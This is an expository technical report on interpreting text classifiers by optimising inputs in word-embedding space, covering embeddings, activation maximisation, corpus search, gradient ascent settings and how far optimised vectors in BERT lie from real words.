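# Optimised inputs in word-embedding space as a way to interpret text classifiers

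## Text classifiers, word vectors and the search for a preferred input

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. The list might be just "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, or twenty topics for posts to internet newsgroups. Nearly all neural network classifiers start by replacing each word with a list of numbers, called its embedding or word vector, and everything that follows is arithmetic on those lists. Anyone can inspect the arithmetic, but a trained network has thousands or millions of weights, and examining them one at a time reveals very little about which features of language affect the output.

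One way to interpret a neural network is to pick a single part of it, such as a neuron or a class output, and search for the input that activates it most while the weights stay fixed. Researchers call this search activation maximisation. The part under study is the target unit, and its "preferred input" is the highest-scoring input the search finds. The technique comes from image networks, where the result is a picture. With text, the obvious place to search is the space of word vectors, and the result is then a list of numbers that usually doesn't match any word.

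### From a sentence to a class score

*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple classifier that sorts posts from the 20Newsgroups collection into twenty categories, such as motorcycles and space. It was trained on 11,314 posts and tested on 7,532. A tokeniser first splits each post into tokens, the items in the model's vocabulary. Here every token is a whole word, though most newer models also use pieces of words. The program drops punctuation and numbers and keeps the first 400 tokens. It then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of 300 numbers per vocabulary item, and places the rows side by side in the order of the text. A layer of 800 filters scans these rows, two neighbouring words at a time, and the model keeps only each filter's highest response in the post. A final layer combines these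 800 numbers into twenty class scores. The model picks the category with the highest score, which was correct for 80.19% of the test posts.

The lookup has a compact notation, which Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, use for optimising inputs. Write $V$ for the number of items in the vocabulary and $d$ for the count of numbers per item, so that the embedding matrix $M$ has $V$ rows and $d$ columns. A one-hot vector is a list of $V$ entries, all zero except for a single 1 at the position of the token in question. Stack the one-hot vectors of a text of $T$ tokens into a matrix $X$, and the sequence of embeddings is

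$$E = XM.$$

Multiplying a one-hot vector by $M$ simply copies out one row. For a case small enough to check by hand, take the toy vectors of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*. They counted how often three context words occur within four words of *cherry*, *strawberry*, *digital* and *information* in a corpus of four snippets:

| | pie | computer | a |
|---|---|---|---|
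| digital | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| information | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cherry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| strawberry | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If these four rows are $M$, the two-token text "digital cherry" becomes

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0 \\ 1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of $X$ must contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. But the layers above the lookup take $E$ as input, and they will compute an activation for any $T \times d$ block of numbers, even if its rows do not occur in $M$. This makes it possible to search for inputs in embedding space, but it also causes most of the problems with the results.

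Much of what happens to $E$ next consists of dot products. To take the dot product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results: for *cherry* and *strawberry* that is $1\times2 + 0\times0 + 1\times0 = 2$, and for *cherry* and *digital* it is 0. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so *cherry* has length $\sqrt{2}$ and *strawberry* has length 2. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths,

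$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|},$$

which gives about 0.71 for *cherry* and *strawberry* and 0.5 for *cherry* and *information*. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths matters because, as Singh (2024) notes in *Natural Language Processing*, the raw dot product is biased by length. In Jurafsky and Martin's Wikipedia counts, *data* and *computer* appear 1,683 and 1,670 times near *digital*, and 3,982 and 3,325 times near *information*, a more frequent word. With these counts as vectors, the dot product of *digital* with *information* is about 12.3 million, more than twice its dot product with itself (5.6 million), so the raw measure rates *digital* as more similar to *information* than to itself. The cosine of the two words is 0.996, just below the 1 that any word scores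 with itself.

A filter in a convolutional classifier is itself a vector of weights, and it computes a dot product with a window of the text. In the standard design, from Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, a filter $w$ covering $h$ words produces at position $i$ the value

$$c_i = f(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b),$$

where $x_{i:i+h-1}$ is the $h$ word vectors joined end to end, $b$ is a constant and $f$ is a simple non-linear function (Kim's sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone). The largest $c_i$ in the sentence becomes that filter's output. Kim used 100 filters each for windows of three, four and five words. The last layer turns the resulting 300 values into one score per class, and a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, converts them into probabilities.

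Recurrent networks process tokens in order and update a hidden state, a vector that carries information forward, so a unit's activation at one word can depend on any earlier word. LSTMs and GRUs are the common types. Transformers, the design behind current large language models, process all the tokens in parallel. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates the vector at each position with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions. After a few layers, the vector for *bank* in a sentence about rivers differs from the one in a sentence about loans. In this report, "word embedding" always means the row of $M$ at the input, which is the same in both sentences.

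### How words get their vectors

The numbers in $M$ are learned in training, mostly on the basis of the distributional hypothesis from 1950s linguistics, which says that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic, is served over rice and has leaves, will take it to be similar to spinach and chard.

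Word2vec, the family of methods that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turns this into an optimisation problem. Many earlier systems had treated words as bare positions in a vocabulary list, with no notion that two of them might be alike. In the skip-gram version of word2vec every word $w$ has an input vector $v_w$, which is the embedding one keeps, and an output vector $v'_w$ for its role as somebody else's neighbour. Training passes over a large corpus and adjusts both so as to predict the words around each word, with

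$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(v'_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_u \exp(v'_u \cdot v_w)}$$

as the probability of finding $c$ near $w$. Suppose two words keep the same company. Both their input vectors then need large dot products with the same output vectors, and the easiest way to arrange that is for the two to point in much the same direction. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) attributes the method's success to this convergence, and *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives *school* and *university* as a pair that training pushes together.

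Words that appear in similar contexts can still have different meanings. People write "a good film" and "a bad film" in the same places, and *Vector representations of text data in deep learning* (2019) warns that the two adjectives can therefore end up with similar vectors, which makes it harder to tell praise from complaint. Kim started from word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News, and either kept them fixed while training the rest of the classifier or fine-tuned them as well. Among the fixed vectors, the nearest neighbour of *bad* by cosine similarity was *good*. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the nearest neighbours of *bad* were *terrible*, *horrible*, *lousy* and *stupid*, and *bad* was no longer among those of *good*. Fine-tuning also moved tokens that had started with random vectors because they had no pre-trained ones. The exclamation mark, for example, ended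 up next to *lush*, *beautiful* and *terrific*.

The gain in accuracy was small by comparison. On positive and negative sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Kim's classifier reached 86.8% with fixed vectors and 87.2% with fine-tuned ones (against 82.7% when all the vectors started at random), and fine-tuning lowered accuracy very slightly on two of his seven datasets. So a classifier can work well with an embedding matrix in which *good* and *bad* are neighbours, because its later layers can use the small differences between them. Interpreting a point in that space by its nearest word can therefore mislead, since nearness in a fixed matrix reflects the contexts in which words appear in Google News, not the distinctions that the classifier draws.

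### Activation maximisation in image networks

The name and the first general statement of the method come from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Let $\theta$ be the weights of a trained network and $h_{ij}(\theta, x)$ the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$ on input $x$. Holding $\theta$ fixed, they looked for

$$x^* = \underset{x \,:\, \|x\| = \rho}{\arg\max}\; h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

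that is, for the input of a set length $\rho$ with the highest activation. Ordinary training computes how the output changes with each weight and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation computes how the activation changes with each number in the input and adjusts the input. Erhan and colleagues tried it on networks for handwritten digits and for small patches of natural photographs, and found to their surprise that nine different random starting points mostly led to the same pattern.

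Finding the preferred input of a first-layer unit requires no search, because the best input of a given norm is proportional to the unit's weights. One of Kim's three-word filters, with 300 numbers per word, has 900 weights, and its preferred input is those weights split into three vectors of 300. Training does not force any of these vectors to match a row of the embedding matrix.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*) optimised images for classes instead of the hidden units used in earlier work. Their network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They maximised $S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$, the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ minus a penalty on large pixel values, and got images in which several views of the object overlap. They used the score before the softmax because the probability after it can rise merely because the scores of other classes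 fall. Images optimised for probability were also less clear.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the main difficulty with this search. Without constraints, it tends to end in high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. Most of the progress between 2009 and 2017 therefore consisted of adding constraints, such as blurring the image, shifting it about during the search, or keeping it close to what a separate model of natural images can produce. A strong constraint, however, can put things into the picture that come from the constraint and not from the network. The method is still used for images. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and got recognisable ladybirds and pineapples from the convolutional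 networks and more diffuse shapes from the transformer.

All of this work rests on an assumption that Erhan and colleagues spelled out, namely that inputs "can be displayed and are meaningful for humans". Any array of pixel values is a picture of something, if only of static. Even when the search fails, a person can look at the result and see that it failed. Poerner and colleagues write the direct counterpart for text as

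$$\underset{E}{\arg\max}\; f(E),$$

where $f$ is the activation of the target unit and $E$ is free to be any sequence of vectors. But there is no way to display a vector of 300 numbers as language. The only points with names are the rows of $M$, perhaps 20,000 of them scattered through a 300-dimensional space, and in Poerner and colleagues' experiments the optimised vectors had an average cosine of just 0.24 with the closest of these.

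### The alternative: searching a corpus

The standard way to avoid the problem is to use only existing text. Researchers run a corpus through the network, record the target unit's activation at every point, and keep the passages with the highest values. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) call these passages a unit's top K contexts in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. Their model, Imaginet, processes image captions with two recurrent networks that share one embedding matrix. One predicts the next word of the caption and the other predicts visual features of the picture. The top contexts are often easy to label. One unit in the visual network responded most to captions about cables, laptops and camera parts. High-ranking contexts for a unit in the language network included "other cars driving", "engine car traveling" and "watches cars racing", which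 Kádár and colleagues interpreted as a response to a template of a vehicle followed by a verb of transport.

The advantages of corpus search are that its results are always readable, they are the kind of input the network will receive in use, and they can include passages with middling activations as well as extreme ones. Olah and colleagues count this variety as a strength of real examples, because a single optimised image may show only one of several things a unit responds to.

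The reader still has to work out what the top passages have in common. Erhan and colleagues complained that one must decide how many examples to keep and how to combine them, and that only part of each example may be responsible for the activation. A bigger corpus may not help, because people hardly ever write some combinations of words. For example, captions contain "cars driving" but almost never "driving cars other", so the vehicle unit's top contexts would look much the same whether the unit depends on word order or only on the presence of the two kinds of word. Poerner and colleagues point out more generally that a search may suggest that a neuron has learned grammar when the corpus just lacks ungrammatical inputs. Features that always occur together raise the same difficulty. Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimising inputs is that it can separate what causes an activation from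 what merely accompanies the cause.

If a unit responds to two things that people seldom mention in one sentence, the highest-scoring corpus passages may show only one of them. Poerner and colleagues found a likely case in their own copy of Imaginet, in the output unit for *race* as the next word. The best five-word passage from the captions was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. An optimised input, found by searching over mixtures of words with the Gumbel-softmax technique, was "horsed horseback motocycles [sic] enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32. This suggests that the unit responds to motorcycle racing as well as horse racing, which the corpus passage did not show. Measuring how much "motocycles" contributed requires removing the word and running the network again.

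## How to run gradient ascent on word vectors

Gradient ascent begins with some block of input vectors $E$ and repeatedly moves it a short way in the direction in which the target unit's activation rises fastest. If $f(E)$ is the activation and $\eta$ the step size, one step is

$$E \leftarrow E + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial E}.$$

The gradient $\partial f/\partial E$ has the same shape as $E$, $T$ rows of $d$ numbers, and each entry is the rate at which the activation changes with one number of the input. Software for training networks already computes gradients for the weights and only has to continue the calculation down to the input. A full run goes as follows:

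1. Choose the target unit and the point in the network at which to read its activation.
2. Choose the number of positions $T$ and decide which of them the search may change.
3. Fill the free positions with starting vectors.
4. Run the input through the network, compute the gradient and take a step.
5. If any vector has grown too long, shorten it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the activation stops rising, then start again from other vectors and compare the results.

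A poor choice at any of these steps still produces a set of vectors, and it is hard to tell from a list of 300 numbers whether the search has worked.

### Choosing the target unit

For a class output, the usual target is the score before the softmax, as with images. The probability is less suitable because it also depends on the other classes' scores and because it flattens out as it approaches 1. A class's probability $p$ changes with its score at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The search therefore almost stops once the classifier is confident, even if the vectors could still change a lot. *Feature Visualization* mentions this kind of difficulty as another possible reason why images optimised for probability come out worse.

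With only two classes, the raw score can be a misleading target because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. A vector that adds 5 to both scores has no effect on the label, yet it raises the target by 5 if the search maximises the positive score. Using the difference as the target avoids this, and the difference does not flatten out.

The activations of hidden units can level off too. In a GRU, each hidden unit's candidate value passes through tanh, which never exceeds 1 and reaches 0.995 for an input of 3. Many quite different texts can therefore come close to the maximum. Poerner and colleagues found single GRU units too easy to maximise for a useful comparison of search methods, so they grouped units whose activations rose and fell together on short passages from the corpus and maximised each group's mean activation.

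The classifier may not use the unit at all, so this is also worth checking. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained small convolutional networks to separate positive from negative reviews. Each filter's output counts towards one class more than the other. For each filter, they looked for the lowest threshold above which that class matched the network's final decision at least 75% of the time, then set every output below the threshold to zero. On film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values that reach the last layer, and accuracy rose slightly. For one filter, the threshold removed 99.99% of the values. Gradient ascent would find a preferred input for that filter as readily as for any other, and the result would not show that the network can do without it.

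In *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019) choose their targets by how much each position in the first layer contributes to the class score. They run a test sentence through a convolutional classifier, multiply the activations at each position by the gradient of the class score, and target the three positions with the highest products. In their film-review network, each position has 128 activations, one per filter, and a separate search for each would be slow. They therefore treat the list of activations at a position, $a$, as one direction and maximise $a \cdot a'$, where $a'$ is the list that the optimised input produces at the same position. The result describes what the layer detected at that position in one review, which may differ from what any single filter responds to most.

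### Input length, fixed positions and starting vectors

For a first-layer filter, the natural input length is the filter's window. Each first-layer position in Yuan and colleagues' networks covers five words, and a vector outside those five has a gradient of zero, so gradient ascent would never change it.

When the target is a class output, the experimenter has to choose the input length. Without padding, a ten-word input contains eight windows of three words, seven of four and six of five. Each of Kim's 300 filters passes on its response to only one of these windows, so on average each window supplies the responses of a dozen or more filters. Neighbouring windows also share most of their words, so the optimised vectors are a compromise between many filters. A longer input would let some of these filters respond to separate words.

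Some positions should stay fixed. BERT, a transformer language model that Google published in 2018, expects one special token at the start of every input and another at the end. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler let their search change these two tokens along with the words, and it failed completely. They searched over mixtures of words, but the same caution applies to free vectors. It is also possible to fix every word except one and search for the vector in that position that raises the activation most, given the rest of the sentence. Bäuerle and Wexler succeeded more often with single words than with whole sentences, but a single-word result holds only for the sentence they started from.

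The starting vectors may be zeros, random numbers or real words. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros. In a text classifier of Kim's type, starting from zeros can fail immediately, because each filter's response is then just its constant $b$. If $b$ is negative, the function that sets negative values to zero also sets the gradient to zero. Random vectors mostly avoid this problem, but different ones may lead to different results. Erhan and colleagues kept the best of nine runs for each unit. Their runs agreed closely for image patches of 12 by 12 pixels, but not for patches of 20 by 20. A search that starts from a real sentence may keep some of its words only because they were there at the start. Bäuerle and Wexler started from the highest-scoring sentences in a corpus.

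### Limiting the length of the vectors

Yuan and colleagues report that without a limit their search does not converge, because the target keeps increasing. These classifiers consist of dot products, maxima and the function that zeroes negative values, so if we ignore the constants $b$, doubling the length of every input vector doubles the scores. Once the target is positive, the search can therefore always raise it by lengthening the vectors without changing their direction.

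There are two common ways to keep the input from growing too long. Erhan and colleagues rescaled it after every step to the average length of the examples in the dataset. For word vectors, the obvious equivalent is the average length of the rows of $M$. Yuan and colleagues subtract a penalty $\lambda\|E\|^2$ from the target, with $\lambda = 0.004$ for film reviews and 0.002 for news, and also reward the vectors for resembling one another. These values of $\lambda$ are of little use for other networks. For a linear unit with weights $w$, the penalised optimum is $w/2\lambda$. If $w$ has length 1, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 gives an optimised vector of length 2, while 0.004 gives one of length 125.

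Without either remedy, the vector's length depends on the number and size of the steps, so the researcher learns little from comparing the final activations of two units. Transformers are a partial exception, because they usually rescale vectors between layers. This may be why *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) could maximise the activations of BERT's neurons without any penalty.

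Erhan and colleagues stopped gradient ascent once the activation barely increased. This rule is sensible as long as the steps are not too small. Yuan and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each number separately, with a learning rate of 0.0002. With a steady gradient, Adam moves each number by roughly the learning rate per step, so a change of 1 takes about 5,000 steps. Over a few hundred steps, the activation could look flat while still rising slowly. *Feature Visualization* reports a similar pattern for images, which kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially.

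### An example with three words

Suppose a unit computes $f(e) = w \cdot e$ for a single word vector $e$ of two numbers, with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so with a step size of 0.5, each step adds $(0.3, 0.4)$. We start at $e = (1, 0)$ and shrink $e$ to length 2 whenever it is longer.

| Step | After the step | Length | After shrinking | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |
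| 1 | (1.30, 0.40) | 1.36 | (1.30, 0.40) | 1.10 |
| 2 | (1.60, 0.80) | 1.79 | (1.60, 0.80) | 1.60 |
| 3 | (1.90, 1.20) | 2.25 | (1.69, 1.07) | 1.87 |
| 4 | (1.99, 1.47) | 2.47 | (1.61, 1.19) | 1.92 |

By step 20 the vector is $(1.21, 1.59)$ and is approaching $(1.2, 1.6)$, where the activation is exactly 2. This is the highest activation possible under the length limit, because $w \cdot e$ is the product of the two vectors' lengths (1 and at most 2) and the cosine of the angle between them, which is at most 1. Without the limit, the activation would rise by 0.5 at every step and reach 50.6 after 100 steps.

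Now let the vocabulary consist of three words:

| Word | Vector | Activation | Length | Cosine with optimum | Distance to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| great | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.56 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| table | (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.06 |

*Superb* is the nearest word to the optimised vector by either measure, but *great* activates the unit about one and a half times as strongly. Projecting the vector to its nearest word therefore misidentifies the word that activates the unit most strongly, even though the search worked perfectly.

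The cause is the length of the word vectors. Write $\rho$ for the length limit, so that the optimum is $e^* = \rho w/|w|$. Its cosine with a word vector $e$ is

$$\cos(e^*, e) = \frac{w \cdot e}{|w|\,|e|}.$$

Since $|w|$ is the same for every word, cosine ranks the vocabulary by activation divided by length. *Great* has the higher activation but is almost twice as long as *superb*, and so it comes out lower. The squared distance is

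$$|e^* - e|^2 = \rho^2 - 2\rho\,\frac{w \cdot e}{|w|} + |e|^2,$$

which also counts against long vectors through its last term, though less and less as $\rho$ grows. With a limit of 3 instead of 2, the optimum is $(1.8, 2.4)$, and *great* becomes the nearest word by distance (1.80 against 1.98 for *superb*). So the word that a researcher reads off can depend on the length limit as well as on the unit.

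The search was unnecessary, as it is for any first-layer unit, because the optimum $(1.2, 1.6)$ is $2w$. Computing $Mw$ is enough to find the word that activates a linear unit most, because it gives the unit's activation for every word in the vocabulary.

### Filters that cover several words

A convolutional filter extends the same arithmetic to several positions. Let $w_i$ be the part of its weights that applies to position $i$ of an $h$-word window. Before the constant and the non-linear function, its response is

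$$f(e_1, \dots, e_h) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \cdot e_i.$$

Each term involves only one word, so the best choice at one position doesn't depend on the choices at the others. If each vector's length is limited to $\rho$, the optimum at position $i$ is $\rho w_i/|w_i|$. If the limit applies to the whole window, positions with larger weights get longer vectors. For example, if the weights have lengths 3 and 4 and the total limit is 5, the two optimised vectors have lengths 3 and 4. A position with very small weights gets a very short vector, but that vector still has a nearest word by cosine, so its length is worth checking before interpreting the word.

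Jacovi and colleagues used this decomposition to compare real text with the best that a filter could get. Their main example is a classifier trained on 200,000 reviews of electronic products, with word vectors of 50 numbers. For each filter they searched the corpus for the passage with the highest response. They then took the highest-scoring vocabulary word at each position separately and added up the scores. Three of the filters gave these results:

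| Source | Passage | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| found | poorly designed junk | 5.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 7.31 |
| assembled | poorly displaying landfill | 5.47 | 3.06 | 1.75 | 10.28 |
| found | still working perfect | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.62 | 6.42 |
| assembled | saves delight invaluable | 2.52 | 2.29 | 4.19 | 9.00 |
| found | a mediocre product | 0.35 | 3.11 | 3.45 | 6.91 |
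| assembled | began mediocre product | 1.86 | 3.11 | 3.45 | 8.42 |

Averaged over all filters, the best passages in the corpus scored 30% (2.5 points) lower than the best assembled ones, and they almost never reached the maximum at every position. Free vectors would score at least as high as the assembled words, provided the length limit allows vectors as long as those of the words.

Jacovi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that "saves delight invaluable", which the corpus lacks, shows what the filter really responds to. In the filter of "still working perfect", the word *crt* (an old type of screen) has one of the highest scores at position 1 (2.10), but people seldom or never write it just before other words that this filter scores highly. A passage with *crt* in that position therefore rarely produces the filter's highest response in a review, so training has had little occasion to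 correct the score, which Jacovi and colleagues call "essentially random". Gradient ascent uses such scores just as it uses those that training has shaped. The optimum accurately reflects the filter's weights, but part of it may reflect the filter's response to inputs that had no influence on how the classifier learned.

Another reason for the gap is that one filter can detect several families of phrases. Jacovi and colleagues took a filter trained on Yelp business reviews and grouped its high-scoring passages by their scores at each word position. About 83% formed a group with phrases such as "was super intriguing", in which the last word contributes most (1.01, 3.16 and 5.84, a total of 10.01). The other 17% were phrases such as "go wrong bringing", in which the first two words contribute most (3.97, 4.12 and 1.81, a total of 9.90). These phrases score highly on a positive filter because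 Yelp reviewers mostly write that you "can't go wrong". Combining the highest score at each position in these two examples gives "go wrong intriguing", which has a higher total than either phrase (13.93) but belongs to neither family. A reader who saw only this combination would have trouble working out either pattern.

Filters also respond to the absence of particular words, by giving those words negative scores. One positive filter in the electronics classifier gives "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42. Replacing *surprisingly* with *not* lowers the total to 1.70, because *not* contributes −3.4 at the second position, where *surprisingly* contributed 4.32. At the first position *not* contributes −2.6, and "not very satisfied" scores 4.66, compared with 9.26 for "am very satisfied". Jacovi and colleagues found these cases by searching the corpus for passages that differ from a high-scoring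 passage by one word and score far lower.

Maximising the response would never find the word *not*. Sensitivity to negation is among the most useful things to know about a sentiment classifier, and for a linear filter it is easy to recover by ranking the vocabulary at each position from the lowest score upwards, or by minimising the response with gradient descent. The minimising vector is the maximising one with its sign reversed. Units in deeper layers lack this symmetry, so minimising their activation takes a separate search.

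### What non-linear layers change

Simonyan and colleagues note that near any given input $I_0$ a deep network's class score is approximately linear,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b,$$

where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. Gradient ascent relies on this approximation at every step. What distinguishes a deep unit from the toy example is that $w$ changes as the input moves, so the end point is no longer a copy of any one set of weights and the search can reveal something that is hard to read off the network directly.

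How much gradient ascent adds depends on the unit. Erhan and colleagues work out the gradient for a second-layer unit whose first-layer inputs pass through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As long as the first-layer units are not close to 0 or 1, the gradient points roughly along the sum of the first-layer weight vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target unit. The search therefore starts by following this weighted sum and departs from it as some first-layer units approach 1.

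The starting point can now determine the result. Suppose that a unit outputs the larger of two linear scores, $w \cdot e$ with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ as before and $u \cdot e$ with $u = (0.72, -0.54)$. At the old starting point $(1, 0)$ the scores are 0.60 and 0.72, so the gradient is $u$, and the search ends at $(1.6, -1.2)$, where the activation is 1.8. A search from $(0, 1)$ would instead reach $(1.2, 1.6)$, where the activation is 2. Both end points are informative because the unit responds to two directions, and a researcher who keeps only the best run will miss one of them.

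Pooling and zeroing negative responses also block the gradient in places. When a filter keeps only its highest response in the text, its gradient reaches only the window that produced that response, and the other word vectors do not change unless they receive gradient through another filter. A filter whose response is below zero passes no gradient back, even if a somewhat larger change in the input would make its response positive.

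Beyond the first layer, the positions are also no longer independent, because recurrent units and self-attention combine information from several words. The search must then update all positions together. Replacing one optimised vector with a real word also changes which vectors would be best at the other positions, so replacing every vector with its nearest word at once can reduce the activation far more than one would expect from replacing each separately.

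### Searching over word weights instead

Poerner and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on $X$ instead of $E$. Since $E = XM$, this can be done by keeping $M$ fixed and dropping the requirement that each row of $X$ be one-hot. Each position then has $V$ numbers, one weight for every vocabulary item, and its vector is the weighted sum of the rows of $M$. To read the result, one takes the word with the largest weight at each position. The search is larger, with 30,522 numbers per position in BERT instead of 768.

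The two searches take different steps even from the same starting point. Let $G = \partial f/\partial E$ be the gradient for the vectors. By the chain rule, the gradient for the word weights is $GM^{T}$, so a step on $X$ gives

$$X \leftarrow X + \eta\, G M^{T}.$$

Multiply both sides by $M$ to see what happens to the vectors:

$$E \leftarrow E + \eta\, G\, M^{T}M.$$

Ascent on $E$ would have added $\eta G$. Ascent on $X$ multiplies that step by $M^{T}M$, a table of $d \times d$ numbers that depends only on the vocabulary. To see its effect, take any direction $q$ of length 1, written as a column. Then

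$$q^{T}M^{T}M\,q = \sum_{v=1}^{V} (m_v \cdot q)^2,$$

where $m_v$ is the embedding of word $v$. The sum is large if many words lie far from zero along $q$, and small if hardly any do. If the word vectors average to zero, it is $V$ times their variance in that direction. Ascent on $X$ therefore takes long steps where the vocabulary varies most and short ones where it varies little. If the average is not zero, the direction of the average vector gets an extra boost as well.

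For the three-word vocabulary above,

$$M^{T}M = \begin{pmatrix} 3.65 & 1.41 \\ 1.41 & 1.26 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The change of variable multiplies steps by 4.3 along its main direction, $(0.91, 0.42)$, which is close to the direction of *great*, and by 0.6 at right angles to it. If we start from zero weights with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a step size of 1, the first step sets each word's weight to its activation, which is 1.56 for *great*, 1.02 for *superb* and 0 for the third word. The largest weight therefore goes to *great*, the right answer. The resulting vector is $(3.32, 1.85)$, which has a cosine of 0.98 with *great* and 0.85 with *superb*. In this example, at least, the change of variable corrects the error that projection by cosine made.

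The length limit determines whether the final optimum also differs. *Feature Visualization* notes that searching in other coordinates changes the steepest direction, and so may change which of several optima the search reaches, but doesn't move the optima themselves. This holds for the toy unit if the objective penalises the length of $e$, in which case both searches end at the same vector. It doesn't hold if one shrinks the vector after each step, as in the table of steps above. Ascent on $X$ then settles at $(1.75, 0.98)$, with an activation of 1.83 instead of 2. Limiting the weights in $X$ instead of the vectors also favours the vocabulary's main directions.

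*Feature Visualization* recommends a similar change for images, which is to optimise in coordinates where the image data are uncorrelated and every frequency has equal energy. In pixel space, this is equivalent to multiplying each gradient step by the covariance matrix of the data. For text, $M^{T}M$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, up to a constant factor, if the vocabulary is centred on zero. In images, the change reduced high-frequency noise and produced clearer pictures. A drawback with text is that $M^{T}M$ favours the same directions for every target unit, because it depends only on the vocabulary. If the optimised inputs of many units share a theme, $M^{T}M$ may be the reason.

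Unconstrained word weights, like free vectors, grow without limit, and they can also become negative. For the filter that gave *not* a score of −3.4, one step of size 1 from zero would assign *not* a weight of −3.4 at the second position, but a word can't appear a negative number of times in a text. Poerner and colleagues object that such weights are unlike the one-hot vectors used in training, so they then forced the weights to be positive and sum to one. Once they turned the results back into words, neither ascent on $E$ nor unconstrained ascent on $X$ could compete with the passages they found by corpus search.

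## Where optimised vectors lie relative to real words

How much is lost in replacing an optimised vector with a word depends on how far the vector lies from the nearest words. Baeumel and colleagues measured this distance in BERT, in what they describe as the first large-scale attempt of its kind. They used the uncased base version, which has 12 layers of 768 neurons and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. They did not fine-tune the pre-trained model as a classifier, so their target units are hidden neurons rather than class outputs.

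### Single neurons in BERT

Baeumel and colleagues drew 77 neurons at random from each layer, 924 in all. Each input had one free position between BERT's fixed start and end tokens. They ran 5,000 steps of gradient ascent per neuron without a regulariser, using a learning rate of 100 because smaller rates did not converge. They optimised unconstrained word weights, but compared the results with real words in the 768-dimensional space. They also tried every vocabulary item in the free position to find the word that activates each neuron most.

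The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best single words. The optimised vectors were only 1.29 times as long (21.8 against 16.9), so length accounts for little of the difference in activation. Their cosine similarity with the closest word averaged only 0.124. For 99.7% of the neurons, the closest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

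If we ignore constants, a word of average length at a cosine of 0.124 with the optimum would produce about 10% (0.124/1.29) of the optimum's activation in a linear unit. The word closest to the optimum would also usually be the most activating, provided the words had similar lengths. BERT's neurons match neither prediction, so their response must change a great deal between the region of the words and the optimum. The direction that activates a neuron most, far from any word, is therefore a poor guide to how words rank by activation.

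On a straight-line fit, the activation of the optimised vectors fell by 1.87 per layer, from about 53 in the first layer to 32 in the last. The activation of the best words fell by only 0.03 per layer. The cosine similarity between the optimised vectors and their closest words rose slightly with depth, to 0.159 in the last layer.

Baeumel and colleagues also plotted the optimised vectors and the vocabulary in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The two groups occupied separate regions, and about 7,000 of the points, including non-English symbols and unused tokens, formed two further clouds. Points that are separate in two dimensions are also separate in all 768, although overlap in the plot would have proved little.

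Part of this separation may come from how the vectors were built. BERT adds a position vector and a text-segment vector to each token's embedding, and the comparison uses the result. All the words therefore share the same two additions. An optimised input has them too, but its word weights can grow so large that the additions have little effect.

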